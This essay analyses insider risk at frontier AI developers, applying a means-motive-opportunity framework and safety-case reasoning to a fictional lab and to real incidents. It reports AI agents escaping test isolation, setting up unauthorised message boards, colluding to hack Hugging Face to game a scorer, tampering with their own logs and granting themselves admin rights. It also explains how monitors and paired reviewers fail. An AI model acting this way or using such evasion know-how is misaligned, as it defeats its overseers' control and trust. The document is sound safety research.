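Anthropic was unusually frank in its February 2026 risk report, which placed sophisticated insiders outside its ASL-3 standard. Delaney and colleagues take such insiders to include people working with a foreign intelligence service, which would place ASL-3 below SL4. That same month, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy requires security against insiders, recommends that the whole industry guard against them up to and including the chief executive,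 and names SL4. The two documents are compatible if the policy describes a goal and the risk report describes what Anthropic had achieved. An assessor should be careful not to cite the policy as evidence of the security Anthropic had achieved.

According to the August risk report, about half of the text in agents' work passes through one of Anthropic's main monitors at some point, and researchers read about 50 flagged runs a week. The monitoring does not yet cover all use of agents. These figures are more useful for assessing opportunity than a statement that monitoring is in place, because readers can ask about the text that does not pass through a main monitor.

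Some public information about OpenAI comes from people who were unhappy with its security. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that staff had warned senior leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred a thief, but an AI agent can now search it. Three people added that staff often modified internal tools, including the enclosed environments for testing models, and that these changes were not always checked for security problems.

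OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, the main store does not contain model weights, and it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Reuters also reported that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

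Both accounts could be largely true. The sources are anonymous, and some of their complaints may describe arrangements that OpenAI has since changed. But the company's reply about weights doesn't fully answer a complaint about research secrets, since a rival could learn a lot from the code alone. Wide access also helps outsiders, because a stolen account exposes more when its owner can see more. The security firm Hacktron AI said its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' accounts in July and reached the main code store.

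### What tighter access costs

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. This is probably an accurate description of the pressure on these companies.

Restricting and monitoring access has drawbacks. In July 2025 City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that OpenAI had begun to let only approved staff see or discuss certain projects, which frustrated some teams and slowed their work together. At about the same time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*, the company began to block outside network connections unless someone approved them. OpenAI said in August 2026 that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing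 power as the model use being monitored. An open research culture also helps AI companies recruit, and may lead to ideas that a company would miss if it kept its teams apart.

Weak controls can also delay a developer's work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI stopped much of the work in which its most advanced models ran code, and many of those jobs were still on hold in mid-August. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Some of the delay came from new evidence about how dangerous the next model might be, not from weak controls.

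Suppose that tighter access slows Calder's research by 2 per cent, or about one week a year, and that theft of the weights would wipe out a six-month lead over its rivals. The slower pace is then worth accepting if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than roughly one in 26, or about 4 percentage points. Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 200 to 20 lowered the chance that one of them is malicious by about 16 points. If one malicious person in four would steal the weights in a given year, the cut lowers the yearly chance of theft by about 4 points, which roughly offsets the slower research. This comparison counts only Calder's commercial lead. A stolen model could also harm people who have no stake in the company, so a developer that considers only its own interests will spend too little on security.

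The need for speed is a stronger argument against security levels SL4 and SL5, which harm productivity and the company's culture much more and whose benefits RAND's experts disagreed about most. It is a weak argument against closing unused accounts or giving agents their own permissions, which hardly slow anyone down.

Tighter access can also hamper safety work. The 60 people at Calder who lose the most access include those who study the model's internal activity, and their findings are part of the evidence about the model's motives. If each team sees only its own project, fewer people are in a position to notice a falsified test or an executive's secret instructions. OpenAI moved safety research to its new systems first, and Calder could do the same. It should also treat copying and reading differently, because very few people need to be able to copy the weights, while many more can safely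 read test results, records of code changes and the list of people granted exceptions.

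## Combining the factors into a judgement of risk

After assessing means, motive and opportunity separately, Calder's assessor has to combine the findings into a judgement about each harm. An insider needs all three to do deliberate harm. For example, an engineer won't steal model weights without both access to them and a desire to take them. Strong evidence against one factor can therefore be enough to set a harm aside, even if the other two are cause for concern.

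### Safety cases

Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used these structured arguments long before AI developers did. Delaney and colleagues want a safety case to bring together the available evidence and explain the reasoning clearly enough for others to contest it. A safety case need not be a formal proof. Delaney and colleagues ask for one argument about staff and another about AI systems.

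Suppose Calder wants to show that its agents will not copy the weights to an outside server. It could rely on opportunity alone, claiming that all the agents together cannot send out more than 1 per cent of the weights in a year. The evidence would be a limit on outgoing data and a series of failed attempts to get a large dummy file past it. The assessor then looks for objections, such as whether an agent could raise the limit itself. If the permission records and a test show that it couldn't, the argument holds even though nobody knows what the model is inclined to do. But it holds only for this harm and this route, since the limit would not stop an agent from corrupting training data or an employee from walking out with a disk.

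Delaney and colleagues recommend giving evidence on all three factors even when one seems sufficient, because a new finding can undermine any of them.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that when developers are rushed and AI systems write much of the paperwork, a safety case can look coherent even though nobody responsible for the decision understands it. It recommends that assessors look for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the decision at hand. The assumption that means, motive and opportunity are independent is often not true enough for a judgement of risk.

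### Why the factors cannot simply be multiplied

An assessor might estimate the probability of each factor and multiply the three. The correct rule is

P(all three) = P(motive) × P(means, given motive) × P(opportunity, given motive and means)

The conditions matter because people who want to do harm seek skill and access, and because companies give the most access to their most capable people and models.

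At Calder, five of the 5,000 staff are malicious, 30 know the training code well enough to sabotage a model's safety training unnoticed, and 250 can change the code. If malice, skill and access were unrelated, the expected number of people with all three would be 5 × 30/5,000 × 250/5,000, or 0.0015. But Calder probably lets the 30 engineers who know the code best change it. If all 30 can, the expected number is 0.03, or 20 times higher. Some of the thieves whom Whitty and colleagues studied had taken their jobs in order to steal. If one of the five likewise joined Calder to sabotage the code and became one of the 30, the number is at least one.

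The same thing happens with models. A more capable model has greater means, and Calder will also trust it with more tasks and wider permissions. It may be better at finding weaknesses in the safeguards and at recognising tests of its motives. A single upgrade can therefore increase both means and opportunity while making the evidence on motive less reliable.

Analysts of terrorism have argued for years over a similar formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) examined methods that use it to help set priorities for protecting American infrastructure, and identified limitations that can lead defenders to spend money badly. One difficulty is that attackers respond to defences. For example, a thief might be able to copy Calder's weights either from the main servers, with a 20 per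 cent chance of success, or from a backup, with a 10 per cent chance. Calder then secures the main servers better, which cuts the chance there to 5 per cent. An assessor who assumes that the thief will still choose the main servers concludes that the risk has fallen by three quarters. But a thief who knows about the change will go to the backup, so the risk has only halved.

According to the passage quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox favours models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and uses those predictions to choose one. Using this method, Calder would have stopped spending on the main servers once the chance there reached 10 per cent and turned to the backup.

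Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, go further and argue that assessors cannot produce valid probabilities for what attackers will do, because attackers often know things that assessors don't. Ezell, in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, defends probabilistic methods while acknowledging their limits, and proposes testing other approaches alongside them. Brown and Cox's objection is especially strong for insiders, who may have read the risk assessment. But Calder still has to decide who gets access, and a rough calculation can help it compare two options even when the calculation can't establish the true risk of either.

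### A worked example for staff

All the inputs here are invented. Calder has 200 people who can copy the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year. Half of those who attempt it have the means, and people with the means get past the safeguards 20 per cent of the time. The expected number of thefts is

200 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year

or one every 50 years. With the 20 people who keep the ability to copy after Calder tightens access, the answer is 0.002, or one every 500 years.

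That tenfold improvement depends on the remaining 20 people being no more likely than before to attempt a theft. If foreign intelligence services are behind half of the attempts and concentrate on the people who still have access, attempts fall from 0.2 a year to 0.11 instead of 0.02. Expected thefts fall to 0.011 a year, so the cut nearly halves the risk.

The 20 per cent also has to be the success rate among people who have the means, which may differ from the average for everyone who might try. Say that half of the would-be thieves are amateurs, with a 10 per cent chance of having the means and a 5 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards if they do. The other half have a state behind them, and their figures are 90 and 35 per cent. The averages are still 50 and 20 per cent, so a careless assessor would again get 0.02. But most of the people with the means are now the ones with good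 chances, and the correct answer for 200 people is

0.2 × (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.35) / 2 = 0.032

which is 60 per cent higher.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the chance of an attempt, the means figure and the success rate could each be too high or too low by a factor of two, the answer could range from 0.0025 to 0.16, or from one theft in 400 years to one in about six years. Delaney and colleagues consider false precision worse than acknowledged uncertainty, so Calder should report the range.

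### A worked example for agents

Suppose each of 100 AI agents has a 1 per cent chance of being inclined to cause a particular harm, and each inclined agent has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01. This figure is the same whether the agents' inclinations are independent or all 100 share one, but the distribution of outcomes is very different.

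| | Each agent's inclination is independent | All 100 agents share one inclination |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one success | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| Chance of two or more successes | 0.005% | 0.26% |

Calder's agents run on the same weights, so the right-hand column is closer to the truth. There is a 99 per cent chance that the model isn't inclined to do harm, in which case nothing happens. If it is inclined, each of the 100 agents gets a try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent.

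A shared inclination makes it somewhat less likely that any agent succeeds, but more than 50 times as likely that two or more do. For theft of the weights, a shared inclination is slightly less harmful overall, because the first success does nearly all the damage. For sabotage it is much worse, because one corrupted change might do little but several could reinforce one another.

The calculation assumes that each agent's success is independent of the others', which understates the risk to Calder, because a gap in the monitoring that lets one agent through will probably let others through too. But 100 attempts also give Calder many chances to notice one. If it notices one failed attempt in ten, the chance that it misses 99 failures in a row is about 0.003 per cent, and a single confirmed attempt would be evidence against the whole group. These chances to notice help less if the first success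 comes early, or if the model waits for a good moment and so makes few attempts.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Shared weights also weaken any rule that requires two approvals. Suppose a copy of Calder's model reviews the agents' changes and wrongly approves 1 per cent of the harmful ones. Adding a second reviewer whose mistakes were independent would reduce that to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If the second reviewer is another copy that misses the same harmful changes, the figure stays at 1 per cent.

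A model from another company should do better, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, against a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

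The effect of such a correlation is easy to calculate. If two reviewers each miss a proportion p of harmful changes, and their misses have correlation r, they both miss

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 1 per cent and r at 0.77, both reviewers miss 0.77 per cent of the harmful changes, so the second stops less than a quarter of those the first lets through. Forecasting errors differ from failures to spot sabotage, so the right value of r for Calder could be quite different. But even with r at 0.2, in the human range, both reviewers miss 0.21 per cent, about 20 times what they would miss if their errors were independent.

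Calder should therefore measure the overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that having different providers is a weak sign that two models fail independently, and recommends checking measures of similarity against the failures that matter. Calder could show both reviewers the same 1,000 known harmful changes. If each misses ten and their mistakes are independent, they would rarely miss even one of the same changes. If eight of the ten are the same, the second reviewer adds little. A person or a conventional automated test might catch fewer harmful changes overall and still be the better second reviewer, because they miss different ones.

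### Staff and AI systems acting together

Two insiders who each lack a factor can have all three between them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a malicious employee who hijacks a well-behaved model and has it hand over its own weights to a foreign government. In Calder's case it might look like this:

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
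|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator | Lacks the skill to hide a theft | Works for a foreign state | Can copy the weights |
| Calder's model | Has the skill | Not inclined to harm Calder | Cannot reach the weights |
| The two together | Present | Present | Present |

Calder could argue in its safety case for staff that the administrator lacks the means, and in its safety case for AI that the model lacks motive and opportunity. Both arguments could be correct about each insider alone, and the theft could still happen through the two together. Delaney and colleagues allow for staff and AI systems to contribute to the same harm, but they ask for two separate arguments, which makes this possibility easy to overlook. Calder needs a third argument that covers the administrator and the model in combination.

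Help from the model can substantially increase the expected number of thefts. In the example of 200 staff, if this help raises the share of would-be thieves with the means from 0.5 to 0.9 and their chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4, expected thefts rise from 0.02 to 0.072 a year. This increase occurs even though the model has done only what its users asked.

Staff can also help a model cause harm. A model that is inclined to do harm but lacks a permission might persuade an engineer to grant it, perhaps by explaining plausibly that it can't finish its task otherwise. The engineer then supplies the opportunity without having any motive.

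Calder's 5,000 staff and 100 agents make half a million possible pairs, but the assessor doesn't need to examine each one because the agents share one model. For each harm, the assessor can ask which factor each group of staff lacks and check whether the model could supply it. That depends largely on whether the model would refuse, so the 60 people with helpful-only versions need the closest attention, even those with few skills. Calder should also not count an employee and an agent working under that employee's instructions as two approvers.

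### How long each argument lasts

According to Delaney and colleagues, arguments that an insider lacks the means are the most likely to weaken as models improve. They consider arguments that an insider lacks the opportunity strongest when the developer regularly tests the safeguards by attacking them. They expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run.

A lack of means can surely justify a judgement of low risk. METR's assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, left out some tests for sabotage because the model's limited skill as an agent made them unnecessary. By late 2026 newer models were breaking into AISI's hardest mock network on every completed run, so a developer could hardly give the same reason for them. An assessor can roughly estimate how long such an argument will hold. If a harm requires tasks four times as long as the model can now complete, and the length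 of task that models can complete doubles every six months, the argument will hold for about a year, or less if an employee could do the hardest part.

Arguments about the risk from staff go out of date for the same reason, since every improvement in Calder's models also lets its employees do more with them. Some limits last longer, such as a lone thief's lack of a data centre, which a better model won't fix.

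Events at OpenAI support the point about opportunity. Transformer reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI announced that incident a day after disclosing another, in which an unreleased model, told to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was tightening its research systems' isolation, network access and permissions. A safety case that relied on the earlier isolation would have been wrong, even if it had seemed sensible. OpenAI disclosed that the model had posted the results at least ten weeks after it happened, so an outside assessor could have relied on a broken safeguard for months.

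Testing has to be extensive as well as regular. The example of the 100 agents assumed that each succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 300 attempts without a success to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that, because a model that succeeded 1 per cent of the time would still fail 300 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The result also applies only to attackers no more capable than the one tested. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from opportunity to become much harder to maintain once models surpass people at software engineering and cyber security, since such models could find weaknesses that the designers missed.

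The claim about motive needs more qualification. Its logic is sound for AI systems, but the evidence on motive is currently weaker than the evidence on means or opportunity. The tests described earlier miss 40 per cent of hidden tendencies, so passing one reduces a 10 per cent suspicion to about 4.3 per cent. Passing five could reduce it to about 0.1 per cent, but only if the tests' misses were independent. A tendency hidden well enough to pass one test may well pass all five. An argument from motive can also stop holding as soon as Calder retrains or replaces the model.

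Delaney and colleagues call safeguards alone a fragile defence against a powerful misaligned model. Someone who distrusts the tests of motive could fairly say the same of relying on those tests. The disagreement depends on whether researchers will learn to measure motive reliably before models can defeat the safeguards, which nobody knows. Until researchers can measure it reliably, Calder has a good reason to give its agents only as much access as it can defend without trusting them.

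The claim about motive is much less convincing for staff. Calder can't retest and retrain employees as it can a model, and even the best vetting will miss some foreign agents. Most people with access to the weights already have the means to copy them or can get help. A safety case about staff will therefore probably have to rest mainly on their lack of opportunity.

### The marginal-risk standard

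Calder cannot reduce any of these risks to zero, so it needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Some industries use fixed limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and these are only loosely connected to the likelihood of harm.

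Delaney and colleagues propose a relative standard, under which a developer should show that internal use of a model does not add meaningfully to the risk from publicly available AI systems and other tools. There is a good practical argument for this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well, whereas comparing two models is often feasible. The standard also directs effort to where it can help. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies it to models whose weights anyone can download, and concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise treats heightened marginal risk as one reason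 to include a danger in a developer's safety framework.

The main objection is that the baseline rises with each public release. In the earlier uplift example, ten people in 100 completed a harmless test task without AI, and 20 did so with the best public model. Suppose that each later generation of public models adds ten more, until the fifth reaches 60. The first generation doubles the success rate, from 10% to 20%, but the fifth raises it by only a further 20%, from 50% to 60%. Each release looks safer than the last by this measure, even though the number of people who can do the task has risen sixfold overall. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

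Stating increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends, solves part of the problem. The paper points out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, each generation would be reported as adding ten successes per 100 people, which avoids a false impression of improvement. But a developer that accepts ten more each time will still end up at 60. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore separates a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

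The choice of baseline becomes more contentious when it includes competitors. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these frameworks would let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's set conditions for doing so, including that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework partly because it allows the company to justify deployment by marginal risk relative to competitors.

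The companies reason that a criminal who can already use the rival's riskier model gains nothing from theirs. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only if criminals know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. The reasoning is even weaker for models that act on their own. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control, running both nearly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

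A developer's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is high. One participant in *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disputed this. If three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is 99.2 per cent. Without one of them it would still be 96 per cent, so each developer adds only 3.2 points. Each could truthfully call its marginal risk small, but only because the other two are so dangerous. Marginal risk can still be a useful measure, but a low figure does not establish that a situation is safe.

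For Calder, the standard is useful for assessing an employee who wants help with a cyberattack, because the employee could use a public model instead. It is much less useful for an agent that might corrupt Calder's training data. No public model has access to Calder's training systems, so the baseline risk is close to zero and nearly all of the risk is marginal.

Calder can keep the useful part of the standard if it also sets a limit in advance on how many people succeed with its own model. In the test above, Calder might add restrictions on helpful-only versions once 40 people in 100 succeed, even if 40 in 100 already succeed with a rival's public model.

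## The framework applied to AI agents inside developers

Calder is fictional, but METR assessed the means, motive and opportunity of real agents in February and March 2026. In July, agents at one of the companies it had assessed broke into another company. Comparing the assessment with the attack is a rare chance to check how much an assessor can foresee.

### METR's assessment of four developers

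Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the project by giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used agents in their own work. The METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the project, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Its main conclusion concerned the risk of a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

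To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also considered what the companies' agents did at work. The agents were strongest on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as finding software flaws or rewriting an existing program. They completed some projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, the skills a covert operation needs most.

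To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests, in which agents sometimes cheated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the total as 44. METR rated incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded what its user wanted and by what it did to avoid detection. It also looked at what the companies' training rewarded, and gave little weight to staged scenarios. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

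The evidence on opportunity mostly concerned monitoring. The most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read this reasoning had a good chance of detecting a harmful plan. METR based this conclusion partly on information about the models' design, which ruled out long chains of unwritten reasoning, and partly on tests of how well models did without writing anything down. The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many cases of harmful behaviour. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors got past them with modest effort, but METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same because monitors could read their planning.

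### How one weak factor limited the risk

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active company investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This limit came from the agents' weakness at stealth, which is part of means, and from their readable reasoning, which made them easier to monitor. Engineering skill didn't set the limit, and neither did motive, because METR accepted that agents might try.

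A larger deployment is harder to hide because any one agent may expose it. Suppose each rogue agent at Calder has a 1 per cent chance per day of doing something an investigator would notice, independently of the others. Five agents would have about a 30 per cent chance of being discovered within a week (1 − 0.99^35), and five hundred would have a 99 per cent chance of being discovered on the first day.

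This argument assumes that someone investigates warnings, so it gives little reassurance about a company that doesn't follow them up. It also covers only harms that take time, since an agent that can do its damage in an afternoon doesn't need to stay hidden for long. METR itself expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

In May, Wiblin said a second round of METR's stress tests would begin in a few months. No second assessment of all four companies appears to have come out by early November. METR has instead published narrower reviews of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal risk report and described their work as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's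 Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data but covered a different topic, AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full abilities, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity that followed. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of it, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that helped investigate.

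*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence on the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 then joined the attack. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems, though the company says its customers' data was unaffected.

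Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's data, and that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. The agents had found a general way to work out the answers within hours of setting up their message board, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

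Many of these agents had been stuck on tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment that might benefit the rest.

This account of the motive is more convincing than the earlier one because it explains why agents that already had the answers went on to attack. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope and could redact non-public information. Wijk and Cotra had led METR's earlier assessment, so they knew the subject well but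 were not independent reviewers of that assessment.

The attack followed two months of warning signs, which OpenAI sets out in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Began leaving one another notes in a shared software store during training | Reports no action at the time |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at about this time |
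| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store during a test | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Took it offline and added new restrictions |
| 8–13 July | Escaped again and attacked Hugging Face | Had resumed tests on 7 July; did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

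By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the known work using this family of models, and it locked down their weights. It found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Josh Hawley, who chairs a US Senate subcommittee, called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a campaign group sued OpenAI on 29 September, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

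### The attack under the three factors

| | METR's findings, February and March | The attack, July |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Strong engineering; weak stealth | Found unknown software flaws and coordinated hundreds of agents; made little effort to hide from people |
| Motive | Broke rules to finish hard tasks; no known attempt to gain long-term power | Tried to pass blocked tasks and help other agents; no evident long-term plan |
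| Opportunity | Monitors worked but varied in quality | Tests ran with fewer safeguards and little monitoring of reasoning; staff underestimated the warnings |

By sharing discoveries, the agents had increased their means in a way that METR's assessment had not emphasised. This let them reach several goals that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

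The agents' skill at concealment is harder to judge. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small trials. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but an investigator would need to know which logs to trust.

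OpenAI traced part of the motive to training. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for setting it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Such behaviour and cheating both became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

The impossible tasks then gave agents an occasion to act on this tendency. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model has ever solved 198 of them (22 per cent), yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

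As for opportunity, OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial products cut its tendency to compromise systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made both estimates after it knew what to look for, so they are probably generous. The monitoring claim is still plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and METR had already found that reading such reasoning should work. But OpenAI had concentrated that monitoring on agents that wrote code for its staff, so an assessor who assumed that it also covered test agents would have overrated the company's protection.

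### What an earlier assessment would have caught

Suppose an assessor had visited OpenAI on 7 July, the day the tests resumed. The company was running ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models' hacking skills were, so the assessor could not have assumed that the agents lacked the means. METR's incidents already gave good reason to expect agents to break rules when a task was blocked. OpenAI's own training records would have shown this tendency getting worse, though OpenAI discovered this only when it searched them after the attack.

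The evidence on opportunity was even stronger. Agents had reached the internet in May and taken over the shared software store in June, so the assessor could not have relied on isolation, even though nobody could have predicted which unknown flaw agents would use next.

The assessor would have needed to see incident records from several teams. One team had noticed the messages in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand their significance in early July. A review based only on written policies or interviews with those leaders could easily have concluded that the tests were isolated.

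Such an assessment would probably have missed the cooperation. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra explains that she misjudged the attack even after it was public. She had expected a few separate escapes and the theft of answer keys. She was wrong about the number of agents, the volume of messages, what the agents were trying to achieve, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks and their efforts to alter records. Few people were better placed to guess correctly, since she had just helped to lead METR's assessment.

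Cooperation changes the earlier calculation for Calder's 100 agents. If all 100 are inclined to do harm but work separately, one succeeds on average. If an agent that finds a way tells the others and they can all use it, the 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds becomes a 63 per cent chance that all 100 do, so the average rises to 63. An assessor should therefore check whether supposedly separate agents share any service where one could leave something for another to read.

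METR's conclusion about rogue deployments would not have ruled out the attack, because OpenAI had started these agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense. They took unauthorised actions during an authorised test, and The Decoder reports that the intrusion took about two and a half days. In Calder's table of harms, this belongs under an agent starting a cyberattack that nobody asked for. Calder's list of AI insiders includes only the 100 agents with write access to training systems. It should have a separate entry for agents under test, which may have less access but also fewer safeguards.

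The attack mostly fits METR's claim about active investigations. Once OpenAI followed up the alert of 19 July, it took about a day to find the connection and three more to shut down most of the work. But stopping the agents was harder than finding them. Agents had a new message board running within two days of the tests resuming. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This could have happened without the earlier agents planning it. Calder's investigators should search for such material before declaring an incident over.

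More human attention would help only up to a point. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators in September that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In June, however, an automated tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated it decided that the test could go on.

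### What the attack means for defining motive

An assessor looking for a hostile long-term plan would have found no motive in METR's evidence or in the agents at OpenAI. Yet those agents did real harm to a company that had no part in the test. This supports defining motive by conduct. The definition should also cover the tendency to help other agents, because a drive to finish their own tasks doesn't explain why some agents gave up their chance to do so.

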